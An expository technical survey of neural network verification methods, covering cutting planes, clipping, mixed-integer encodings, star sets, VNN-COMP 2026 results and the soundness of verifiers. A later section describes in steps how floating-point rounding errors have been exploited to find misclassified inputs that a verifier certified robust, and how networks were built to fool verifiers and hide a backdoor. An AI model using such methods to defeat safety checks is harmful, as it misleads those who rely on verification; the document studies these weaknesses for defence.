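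Useful inequalities are hard to find. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN's multipliers to general cutting planes and can take these inequalities from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives them from the search. For example, verifying the branch with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive proves that no counterexample has this pair of phases. An SMT solver would record this as a learned clause, whereas BICCOS writes it as an inequality over the variables that represent the phases. The inequality then tightens the bounds in other branches.

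*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on several sets of image classifiers. On the 30 properties of the oval22 benchmark, β-CROWN proved 66.7%. Adding GCP-CROWN's cutting planes raised this to 83.3%, but also raised the average time per proved property from 29 to 64 seconds. BICCOS also proved 83.3%, in 32 seconds on average. On the adversarially trained MNIST network above, β-CROWN proved 71% in this comparison, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76%, just below the limit set by attacks.

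### Curved activation functions

A verifier can split a sigmoid's input range even though a sigmoid has no phases. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN for general activation functions, splits the range of a neuron's input z at a chosen point s into z ≤ s and z ≥ s. For an input between −4 and 4, CROWN's upper line has the value 0.31 at z = −2, where the sigmoid's true value is 0.12. After a split at 0, the sigmoid is convex on the left half, so the line joining its ends is an upper bound, with the value 0.26 at z = −2. Further splits tighten the bounds but never make the curve exactly linear, so the completeness argument for ReLU networks does not apply.

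The comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes vision transformers, which are image classifiers whose layers use several other non-linear functions. A verifier with general splits proved 59% of the properties tested on them. Adding the clipping method described next raised this to 61% and cut the average time from 22 to 11 seconds.

### Clip-and-Verify

α,β-CROWN has usually kept the hidden-neuron bounds that α-CROWN computed at the start of the search. Recomputing them in each branch would tighten every relaxation, but a full pass can take 10 seconds per branch for a network with around 1,000 unstable neurons. Clip-and-Verify, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, gets some of the benefit with much less computation by reusing linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

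Some of these inequalities come from the bound on the output, which rules out part of the input set, much as in CORA. Others come from splits. If a branch assumes that a neuron is active, the neuron's linear upper bound must be at least 0 at every input in the branch.

Clip-and-Verify has two ways of using such an inequality. Suppose a branch of the small network assumes that x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least 0.5, and the same holds for x2 by symmetry. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10 in the case above. On this box, however, x1 + x2 can still be as low as 1.
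- Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to each neuron's bound, using a multiplier, and so gets x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. With a single inequality, the verifier can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting a list of candidates, one per input. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

In one test, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

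On ACAS Xu, complete clipping reduced the number of branches by 78.6%, from 7.2 to 1.5 million, and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. Relaxed clipping left twice as many branches as complete clipping but was slightly faster, at 151 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of branches but increased the total time by 80%, because each branch took much longer. Clipping helped most on hard problems. For the largest of three stability properties of neural controllers, the search without clipping had not finished after three days, while complete clipping needed 29 hours.

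### The mixed-integer encoding

Instead of writing its own search, a verifier can hand the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer linear programs. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues works this way. For each unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the encoding adds a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·δ
h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

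If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If δ is 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z cannot be positive. Optimization researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constants (here u and −l) that make an inequality too loose to have any effect when it should not apply.

The solver itself uses branch and bound, with δ in place of the phase. It first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities then allow the largest h when δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

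h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so the solver's search on the small network also starts with a bound of 3.

The constants have to be as small as possible. Some versions of the encoding use a single constant M, the larger of u and −l, for both inequalities. For a neuron with bounds −0.1 and 2, M is 2, and the relaxation allows h to be as large as 1 at z = 0. With separate constants, h can be at most about 0.1 there.

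Each binary variable can double the number of cases, so researchers have tried to use fewer of them. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

Suppose the solver has to minimize a sum in which |z| has a positive weight. It can replace |z| with a new variable w, where w ≥ z and w ≥ −z, without using a binary variable, because minimizing the sum pushes w down until it equals |z|. If the weight is negative, minimizing pushes w up, so the solver still needs the binary variable δ to keep w equal to |z|.

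Both output weights in the small network are positive, so a lower bound on y needs no binary variables. An upper bound still needs two, so the method saves none in proving that y stays below 2.5. Computing both bounds takes two binary variables in total instead of four. The direct saving applies only to the last hidden layer, because the outputs of earlier layers appear in constraints rather than in the sum to be minimized. Xu and colleagues extend the saving to earlier layers by treating each layer in turn as the last one when they compute the bounds for the next.

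They also claim that, if P ≠ NP, no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP alone would suggest, since an encoding with 10% fewer binary variables could still take exponential time to solve.

The measured gains are moderate. On ten sets of 100 images, the new encoding solved between one and six more images per set than a standard encoding that used the single constant M. On average, it was 1.8 to 23.5% faster when timeouts were counted as the full 2,000-second limit, and 10.0 to 34.4% faster when they were excluded.

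Mixed-integer solvers do best on small networks. On the CIFAR-10 network from the β-CROWN experiment, a mixed-integer verifier timed out on 68% of the properties, compared with 3% for β-CROWN with FSB. But on an MNIST network with five layers of 50 neurons, Xu and colleagues report that the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues timed out in 20 of 100 cases, and β-CROWN on a GPU in 53. β-CROWN's configuration may explain part of this difference, since it ran with default settings and reported no counterexamples, while the other solver found 11. α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks, using bounds from α-CROWN as the constants in the encoding.

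### NeuralSAT: bounds inside an SMT solver

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is based on the design of an SMT solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, it follows the DPLL(T) scheme with clause learning, but its theory solver uses abstraction to check whether a set of phases is possible. A SAT solver therefore decides which neurons to fix, and fast bound computations replace most of the work that Reluplex does with the simplex method.

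On the small network, a search of this kind would learn the same two clauses as the earlier DPLL(T) search, but it would detect each conflict with a fast bound on y. Ordinary branch and bound visits the same three branches but doesn't record why a branch failed, so in a larger network it may reach the same conflict many times.

Clause learning would help little in the example with 100 copies, because every conflict involves the phases of neurons in at least 51 copies, so each learned clause excludes only a tiny share of the phase combinations. Tighter bounds or cutting planes would help much more.

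### Star sets and exact output sets

Each of the methods above searches for a violation of one property. A verifier can also compute the network's exact reachable set and then compare it with any number of unsafe sets. NNV (Vanderbilt University) and nnenum (Stony Brook University) do this with star sets.

A star set has a centre c and direction vectors v1 to vm, like a zonotope, and contains all points

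c + a1·v1 + ... + am·vm

In a zonotope each coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, while the coefficients of a star set can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. An affine layer changes only the centre and the directions, so the result is exact. At a ReLU, the verifier checks whether the neuron's input z can be both positive and negative within the star set. If so, it splits the set in two. One part gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0 and keeps its values. The other gets z ≤ 0, and the verifier sets that neuron's output to 0. Each part is again a star set, and the verifier processes the two separately from the next neuron on.

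In the small network, the coefficients are the inputs themselves, a1 = x1 and a2 = x2. The two ReLUs divide the input square into four star sets, with these hidden outputs:

| Phases | Set of (h1, h2) |
|---|---|
| both active | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active | line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
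| both inactive | the point (0, 0) |

Each of these is a polytope, a bounded set described by linear inequalities. Their union is exactly the set of hidden outputs the network can produce. Here the union is the triangle, since the other three sets lie on its edges. Every point in the triangle satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the exact range of y is [0, 2].

Because the coefficients in each star set still refer to the original inputs, adding the unsafe condition to each set gives every input that violates the property. For the false property that y stays below 1.5, these inputs form a trapezoid with x1 ≥ 0.75 and two small triangles next to it, which together cover about 14% of the square. An SMT solver or branch and bound would normally return only one of them.

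The number of star sets can double at every unstable neuron, so exact computation is practical only if few combinations of phases occur. NNV and nnenum therefore start with approximations. A verifier can keep a single star set by enclosing a ReLU in its triangle instead of splitting, which adds one coefficient and three inequalities. NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries increasingly tight approximations, and uses the exact method only if these fail and the network is small enough. nnenum also combines several levels of abstraction, and Kaulen and colleagues report that it has added linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN.

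Star sets work well when there are few inputs. In competition results that Zhou and colleagues compiled, nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu properties, the same number as α,β-CROWN with Clip-and-Verify. On the image classifiers of the oval benchmark, nnenum proved 3 properties, while β-CROWN proved 20.

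## How much can verifiers prove today?

The collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified in 2017 are still a standard test, so they give a direct measure of progress. Proving one property of one network could take Reluplex two days. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems in the standard set, with a limit of under two minutes per problem. Results on larger and more complicated networks are mixed, and size alone does not explain which ones verifiers can handle.

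### ACAS Xu in 2017

The 45 ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on most or all of the networks and the other six on one network each. Of the 171 property-network pairs, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result | Total time |
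|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2 | "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4 | no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| 5 | "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
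| 7 | no strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | timeout | |
| 8 | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10 | consistent advice in one region of the inputs | 1 each | all proved | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

The running times add up to about ten days, not counting the timeouts. Reluplex avoided most of the possible splits. For property 8, it never nested more than 69 splits, although the network has 300 ReLUs.

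The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice there differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

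### The same networks in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, uses the same ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, which makes 186 instances. Each has a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues list these results for 2026:

| Tool | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Total of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
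| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 |

SobolBox samples the network instead of computing sound bounds, so its 115 "proved" answers are not proofs. Agate produced no valid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a late bug.

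The competition appears to list running times in the order of the properties, so its results can be compared with those from 2017. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, in 0.37 seconds. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with Reluplex's 50 hours, and α,β-CROWN proved property 9 in 2.2 seconds, compared with 28 hours. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on three networks, which Katz and colleagues had left out because the rules do not apply to them.

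Better hardware accounts for part of the speed-up, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck ran on a graphics processor. The competition's times also exclude start-up, which takes 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple, which never splits a case, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so splitting is still essential even on these small networks. Each proof covers one piece of advice and does not establish that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter.

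### How VNN-COMP works

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented cloud machines that cost the same, and each team can choose a machine with a graphics processor or one with more processor cores. An instance is a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, and a smaller extended track had another 245 instances.

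A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" answers earn nothing, and there is no bonus for speed. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, and the others score in proportion to their points. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the highest possible score in the regular track is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
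|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to show what someone without specialist knowledge or large computers can expect from a verifier. It solved about half as many instances as the winner, finding 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. The best tools are therefore ahead mainly in proving properties.

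The scores and the solved counts measure different things. The safeNLP benchmark, a set of small sentence classifiers, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, almost a third, but counts as only one benchmark in the score. The score is also relative to the other tools' results, so a tool can score 100 without solving every instance. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

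α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so those 13 cannot measure further progress under the current time limits. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 190 come from five benchmarks, all of image classifiers.

### Vibecheck

An AI system wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes from instructions in ordinary language. They say in the competition report that they created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

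Vibecheck combines linear bounds with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, all described above. It also runs a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor, which the developers call "maybe new". It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN and received no penalties for wrong answers. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, it found a counterexample that every other tool missed.

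The same group also develops nnenum, which has existed since at least 2020. It came 11th and solved 1,378 instances, fewer than half as many as Vibecheck. This suggests that the programming effort required, which AI now reduces, limited some of the older tools. A newcomer might still not have been able to build Vibecheck in the same way, because Bak has worked on verifiers for years and VNN-COMP lists him as one of its general chairs.

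### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters (weights and biases) and classifies photographs with 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. One of the smallest, in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, has 275 parameters and describes a controller for a drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, but PyRAT and NNV proved none.

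SuperSimple uses the same basic method on every network, which makes it a useful yardstick for difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 161 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 54 |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 26 |
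| Malware classifiers (MalBeWare) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 120 |
| Digit classifiers with slanted digits (Dist Shift) | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 53 |

The number of unstable neurons matters more, because only these need relaxing or splitting. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes benchmarks harder by rewriting a network so that some stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same.

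The small network from the earlier sections can illustrate the idea. On the smaller input set from the first section, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both hidden neurons are always active and the maximum of y is 2. Since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) for every number t, we can replace each hidden output, which equals z here, with

0.75 + ReLU(z − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z)

This does not change y for any of these inputs. But z ranges from 0.25 to 1.25, so all four new neurons are unstable, and the best upper bound on y from the triangle relaxation rises from 2 to 2.25. To prove that y stays below 2.1, a verifier now has to split cases or relax several neurons jointly.

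The size of the input set strongly affects how many neurons are unstable. For one input of an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues measured how long Reluplex took to prove robustness at different distances:

| Distance | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

The network and the input are the same in every row, but the largest distance took about 2,400 times as long as the smallest. In the cersyve benchmark, the input set is the controller's whole state space, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing even though the networks are tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark checks whether an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances. Some of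 the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which can directly affect only the few first-layer neurons in each channel whose patch of the image includes that pixel.

Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces. Most of their weights are also zero. Four verifiers solved all 32 instances.

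How a network was trained also affects how much verifiers can prove about it. α,β-CROWN failed on all ten images tested with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier. The competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers have up to 3.8 million parameters, but their developers used CROWN's bounds during training. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties in the 100 seconds allowed for each, even though the benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can verify.

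### Who chooses the problems

The competition's results do not show what share of practical problems verifiers can solve, because the instances are not a random sample. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half the participating teams vote for it. Teams can also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators.

Benchmark proposers often filter the instances. The α,β-CROWN team removed easy images from its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which lowers the share that tools solve. α,β-CROWN had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances in Challenging Certified Training. Its result of 38 out of 60 therefore reflects how Kaulen chose the instances as well as how hard the networks are.

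The time limits also exclude many hard questions. The rules cap the total time limit for one benchmark at six hours, so a benchmark with 100 instances can allow an average of at most 216 seconds each. α,β-CROWN took 481 seconds to complete one proof in Challenging Certified Training, which would have counted as a timeout under the CIFAR-100 benchmark's 100-second limit.

Tool developers can also tune their settings to the benchmarks, many of which return every year. Fifteen of the 24 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. The NNV team says it adapts its approach to each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version of its code for reproducing the competition results and recommends the main version for everything else. A user with a new network may therefore get worse results than the tools achieve in the competition.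 Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size because of their attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input influences the others. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then converts the results into weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and a division.

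A product of two varying numbers has no phases, and linear bounds on it are loose. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear upper bounds on their product are

a·b ≤ 1 + a − b and a·b ≤ 1 − a + b

Both allow the product to be 1 at a = b = 0, where its true value is 0. As with the sigmoid, splitting the ranges of a and b reduces this error but never removes it.

The competition's vision transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other has three, each with three attention heads. The team also replaced the usual layer normalization with the simpler batch normalization. The classifiers label only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each property allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255, half the smaller distance used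 for the CIFAR-10 networks in Challenging Certified Training.

| Tool | Reported as proved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark leaves out the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and its proposers warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. Excluding ACT, the best result is 123 of 200, although the benchmark also leaves out the easiest images.

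### The distance to language models

Some researchers have started to work on verifying language models. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT project, is about an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. None of the benchmarks described in the 2026 competition report involves verifying a language model.

OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current models. Parameter counts can mislead, but GPT-3 is also harder to verify because it has 96 layers, compared with two or three in the vision transformers, so relaxation errors have far more layers in which to grow. Its developers also did not train it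 to have tight bounds.

Memory is another obstacle. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons. A full table of coefficients linking each of them to each of the 150,528 inputs would take almost 2 terabytes, while the competition's newer graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory. In a convolutional network, each first-layer neuron depends on only a few inputs, so most of the coefficients are zero and a verifier can avoid storing them. An attention layer can connect every part of the input to every other, so fewer coefficients are zero.

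Verifying a network in parts can save memory. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, which divides a problem into a sequence of smaller ones that an existing verifier can handle. For the small network, a first proof could establish that h1 + h2 is at most 2, and a second could use this fact to bound y without using the inputs again. If such an intermediate bound is too loose, CoVeNN refines it. Of 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many as other leading verifiers.

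Another approach is to accept a weaker guarantee. For larger networks and inputs, NNV can use conformal prediction to estimate where the outputs will fall, based on sampled runs of the network. The result holds only with a certain probability, so it is not a proof about every input.

The safeNLP benchmark tests verifiers on two text classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. To build an instance, the proposers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers with the language model Sentence-BERT, and used the smallest box around the results as the input set. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, proving the property in 418 and refuting it in 662. The proofs cover the classifiers but not Sentence-BERT. A new rewording may fall outside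 the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

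## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A verifier's report that a property holds can be misleading for two reasons. The proof may be correct for exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. The verifier may also have a bug that makes it report a property as proved when it has no valid proof.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common choice for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 10^8, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Consider the function

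g(x) = ReLU(x + 10^8) − 10^8

In real arithmetic, g(x) equals x for every x above −10^8. In single precision, 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8, so g(1) is 0, and the same happens for every x between −4 and 4. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so its error here is below 10^−8.

Such an error can make a network unsafe even though the proof of its safety is correct. Suppose we add a layer to the small network so that it outputs

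y' = 2·y − g(y)

In real arithmetic, y' equals y, so y' stays below 2.5. In single precision, g(y) is 0 for every y the network can produce, so y' is 2·y. At the input (0.9, 0), where y is 1.8, the deployed network outputs 3.6.

It may also output 0, because the result depends on the order of the additions. The last layer adds 2·y, −ReLU(y + 10^8) and 10^8. If the computer adds the last two terms first, they cancel and the result is 3.6. If it starts with the first two, it rounds 3.6 − 10^8 to −10^8, and adding 10^8 gives 0.

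### Attacks that exploit rounding

Trained networks rarely contain constants as large as 10^8, but their ordinary rounding errors can be enough. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on robustly trained image classifiers. MIPVerify computes in double precision, while the classifiers ran in single precision. The attack has three steps:

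1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves robustness, and darken it until the proof is about to fail. At the chosen brightness MIPVerify still reports a proof, but lowering the brightness factor by less than 10^−7 makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within distance ε where the correct class leads by the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to patches of that image, staying within ε, until the network misclassifies it.

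The last step works because rounding errors make the output fluctuate. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most 10^−6, the output varied irregularly, although no ReLU changed phase. They tested five PyTorch convolution implementations, on CPUs and GPUs. Each rounds differently, so each needed its own search, and for each they found misclassified images that MIPVerify had ruled out.

The attack needs an image for which the proof has almost no margin. Such images exist whenever a network is robust at some image in a class but does not assign every input to that class. The worst margin within distance ε changes continuously as the image changes. It is positive at a robust image and negative at a misclassified one, so somewhere between them it is positive but as small as we like. Requiring a slightly larger margin in the proof therefore helps only if someone has proved that the rounding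 errors are smaller than that margin. Jia and Rinard conclude that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning cannot solve the problem.

Attackers have an easier task if they can also choose the network, as could happen when a company accepts networks from outside suppliers once they pass verification. Jia and Rinard built a network that made CROWN give a wrong result. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used large constants, much as in g, to build networks whose true robustness differed greatly from what MIPVerify computed. They could also add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answer, to any network without MIPVerify detecting it. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

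### Sound rounding and its limits

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as Singh and colleagues did in DeepZ and DeepPoly. In the example above, suppose a verifier works in single precision and has already bounded y between 0 and 2. It computes that y + 10^8 lies between 10^8 and 10^8 + 8, so g(y) lies between 0 and 8 and y' between −8 and 4. The range for y' includes both 3.6 and 0, so the verifier cannot prove that y' stays below 2.5 and returns "unknown".

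Accounting for rounding error loosens the bounds and slows computation, and these drawbacks are greater for complete verifiers. Jia and Rinard note that SMT solvers can in principle model real or floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that those used for neural networks compute inexactly for speed. Mixed-integer solvers with exact or conservative results existed in 2020, but they were slow and nobody had applied them to networks. Among the competition tools, PyRAT is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

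Even a verifier that rounds soundly may not bound the output of the deployed network. At (0.9, 0), a verifier that rounds outward in double precision computes a tiny interval around 1.8 for y', which contains the exact real value but not the 3.6 that a single-precision program returns. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds what the deployed network returns. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

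Practical soundness is much harder, because the verifier must cover every order of operations that the deployed system might use. A computer can add ten numbers in more than 34 million ways, and on some systems the order varies from run to run. One could instead specify the software and hardware and verify the exact computation they perform. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point errors, although verifying those exactly can be harder in other ways.

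### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Bugs are a separate problem, and they have a long history in this field. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports of incorrect results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted penalised answers for eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | most of those it entered |
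| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |

Tools received penalties for reporting a property as proved when another tool had a valid counterexample, or for reporting a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's large total probably reflects the late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The published totals don't separate the two causes, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties can't be read as 94 false proofs.

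Individual results sometimes narrow down the cause of a penalty. α,β-CROWN lost points on one instance, probably for an invalid counterexample, since no tool produced a valid one that could have contradicted a proof. ACT's results on Dist Shift are more worrying. Of the 72 properties, 64 hold and eight fail. ACT proved all 64, found a counterexample for one of the eight and received penalties on the other seven. It may have wrongly reported those seven as proved, or it may have written invalid counterexamples for them. These penalties are another reason for caution about ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers.

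The count can also be too low, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The competition credited SobolBox, which only samples the network, with 204 proofs and penalised it twice. A low number of penalties is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

Some errors arise before verification starts. The competition's original property format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different versions of the format. Two tools could have checked different properties when given the same file. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

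Developers can also look for bugs by comparing computed bounds with actual runs of the network, as ACT does. If a verifier computes h1 ≤ 0.9 for the small network, the input (1, 0) exposes the error because it gives h1 = 1. This test can find a wrong bound even if the final answer is right, but it cannot show that no wrong bounds remain.

### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Suppose the property is that the small network's output stays below 2.00005, which is true because the maximum is 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0) would still count as a counterexample, because its output of 2 is only 0.00005 below the unsafe set. The competition could then have accepted both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample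 to it.

In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and treated the result in one of three ways:

- If the output lies exactly in the unsafe set, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof receive a penalty.
- If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.
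- If the output misses by more, the answer is incorrect.

The input (1, 0) would now fall into the middle group, and the proof would stand. But ONNX Runtime also rounds. If it computed y' as 3.6 at (0.9, 0), the competition would accept that input as a counterexample and penalise a verifier whose proof about real numbers was correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline decisions under their rule are reproducible but still depend on the program that runs the network.

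### Benchmarks with known answers

If the correct answer is known in advance, the organisers don't have to rely on another tool to expose a false proof. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU for this purpose. It contains 100 random 3SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, with between 2 and 100 variables. Each becomes a network with one hidden layer, much as in the construction by Sälzer and Lange. The network's first output is at least 1 when the input satisfies the formula, and its second is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

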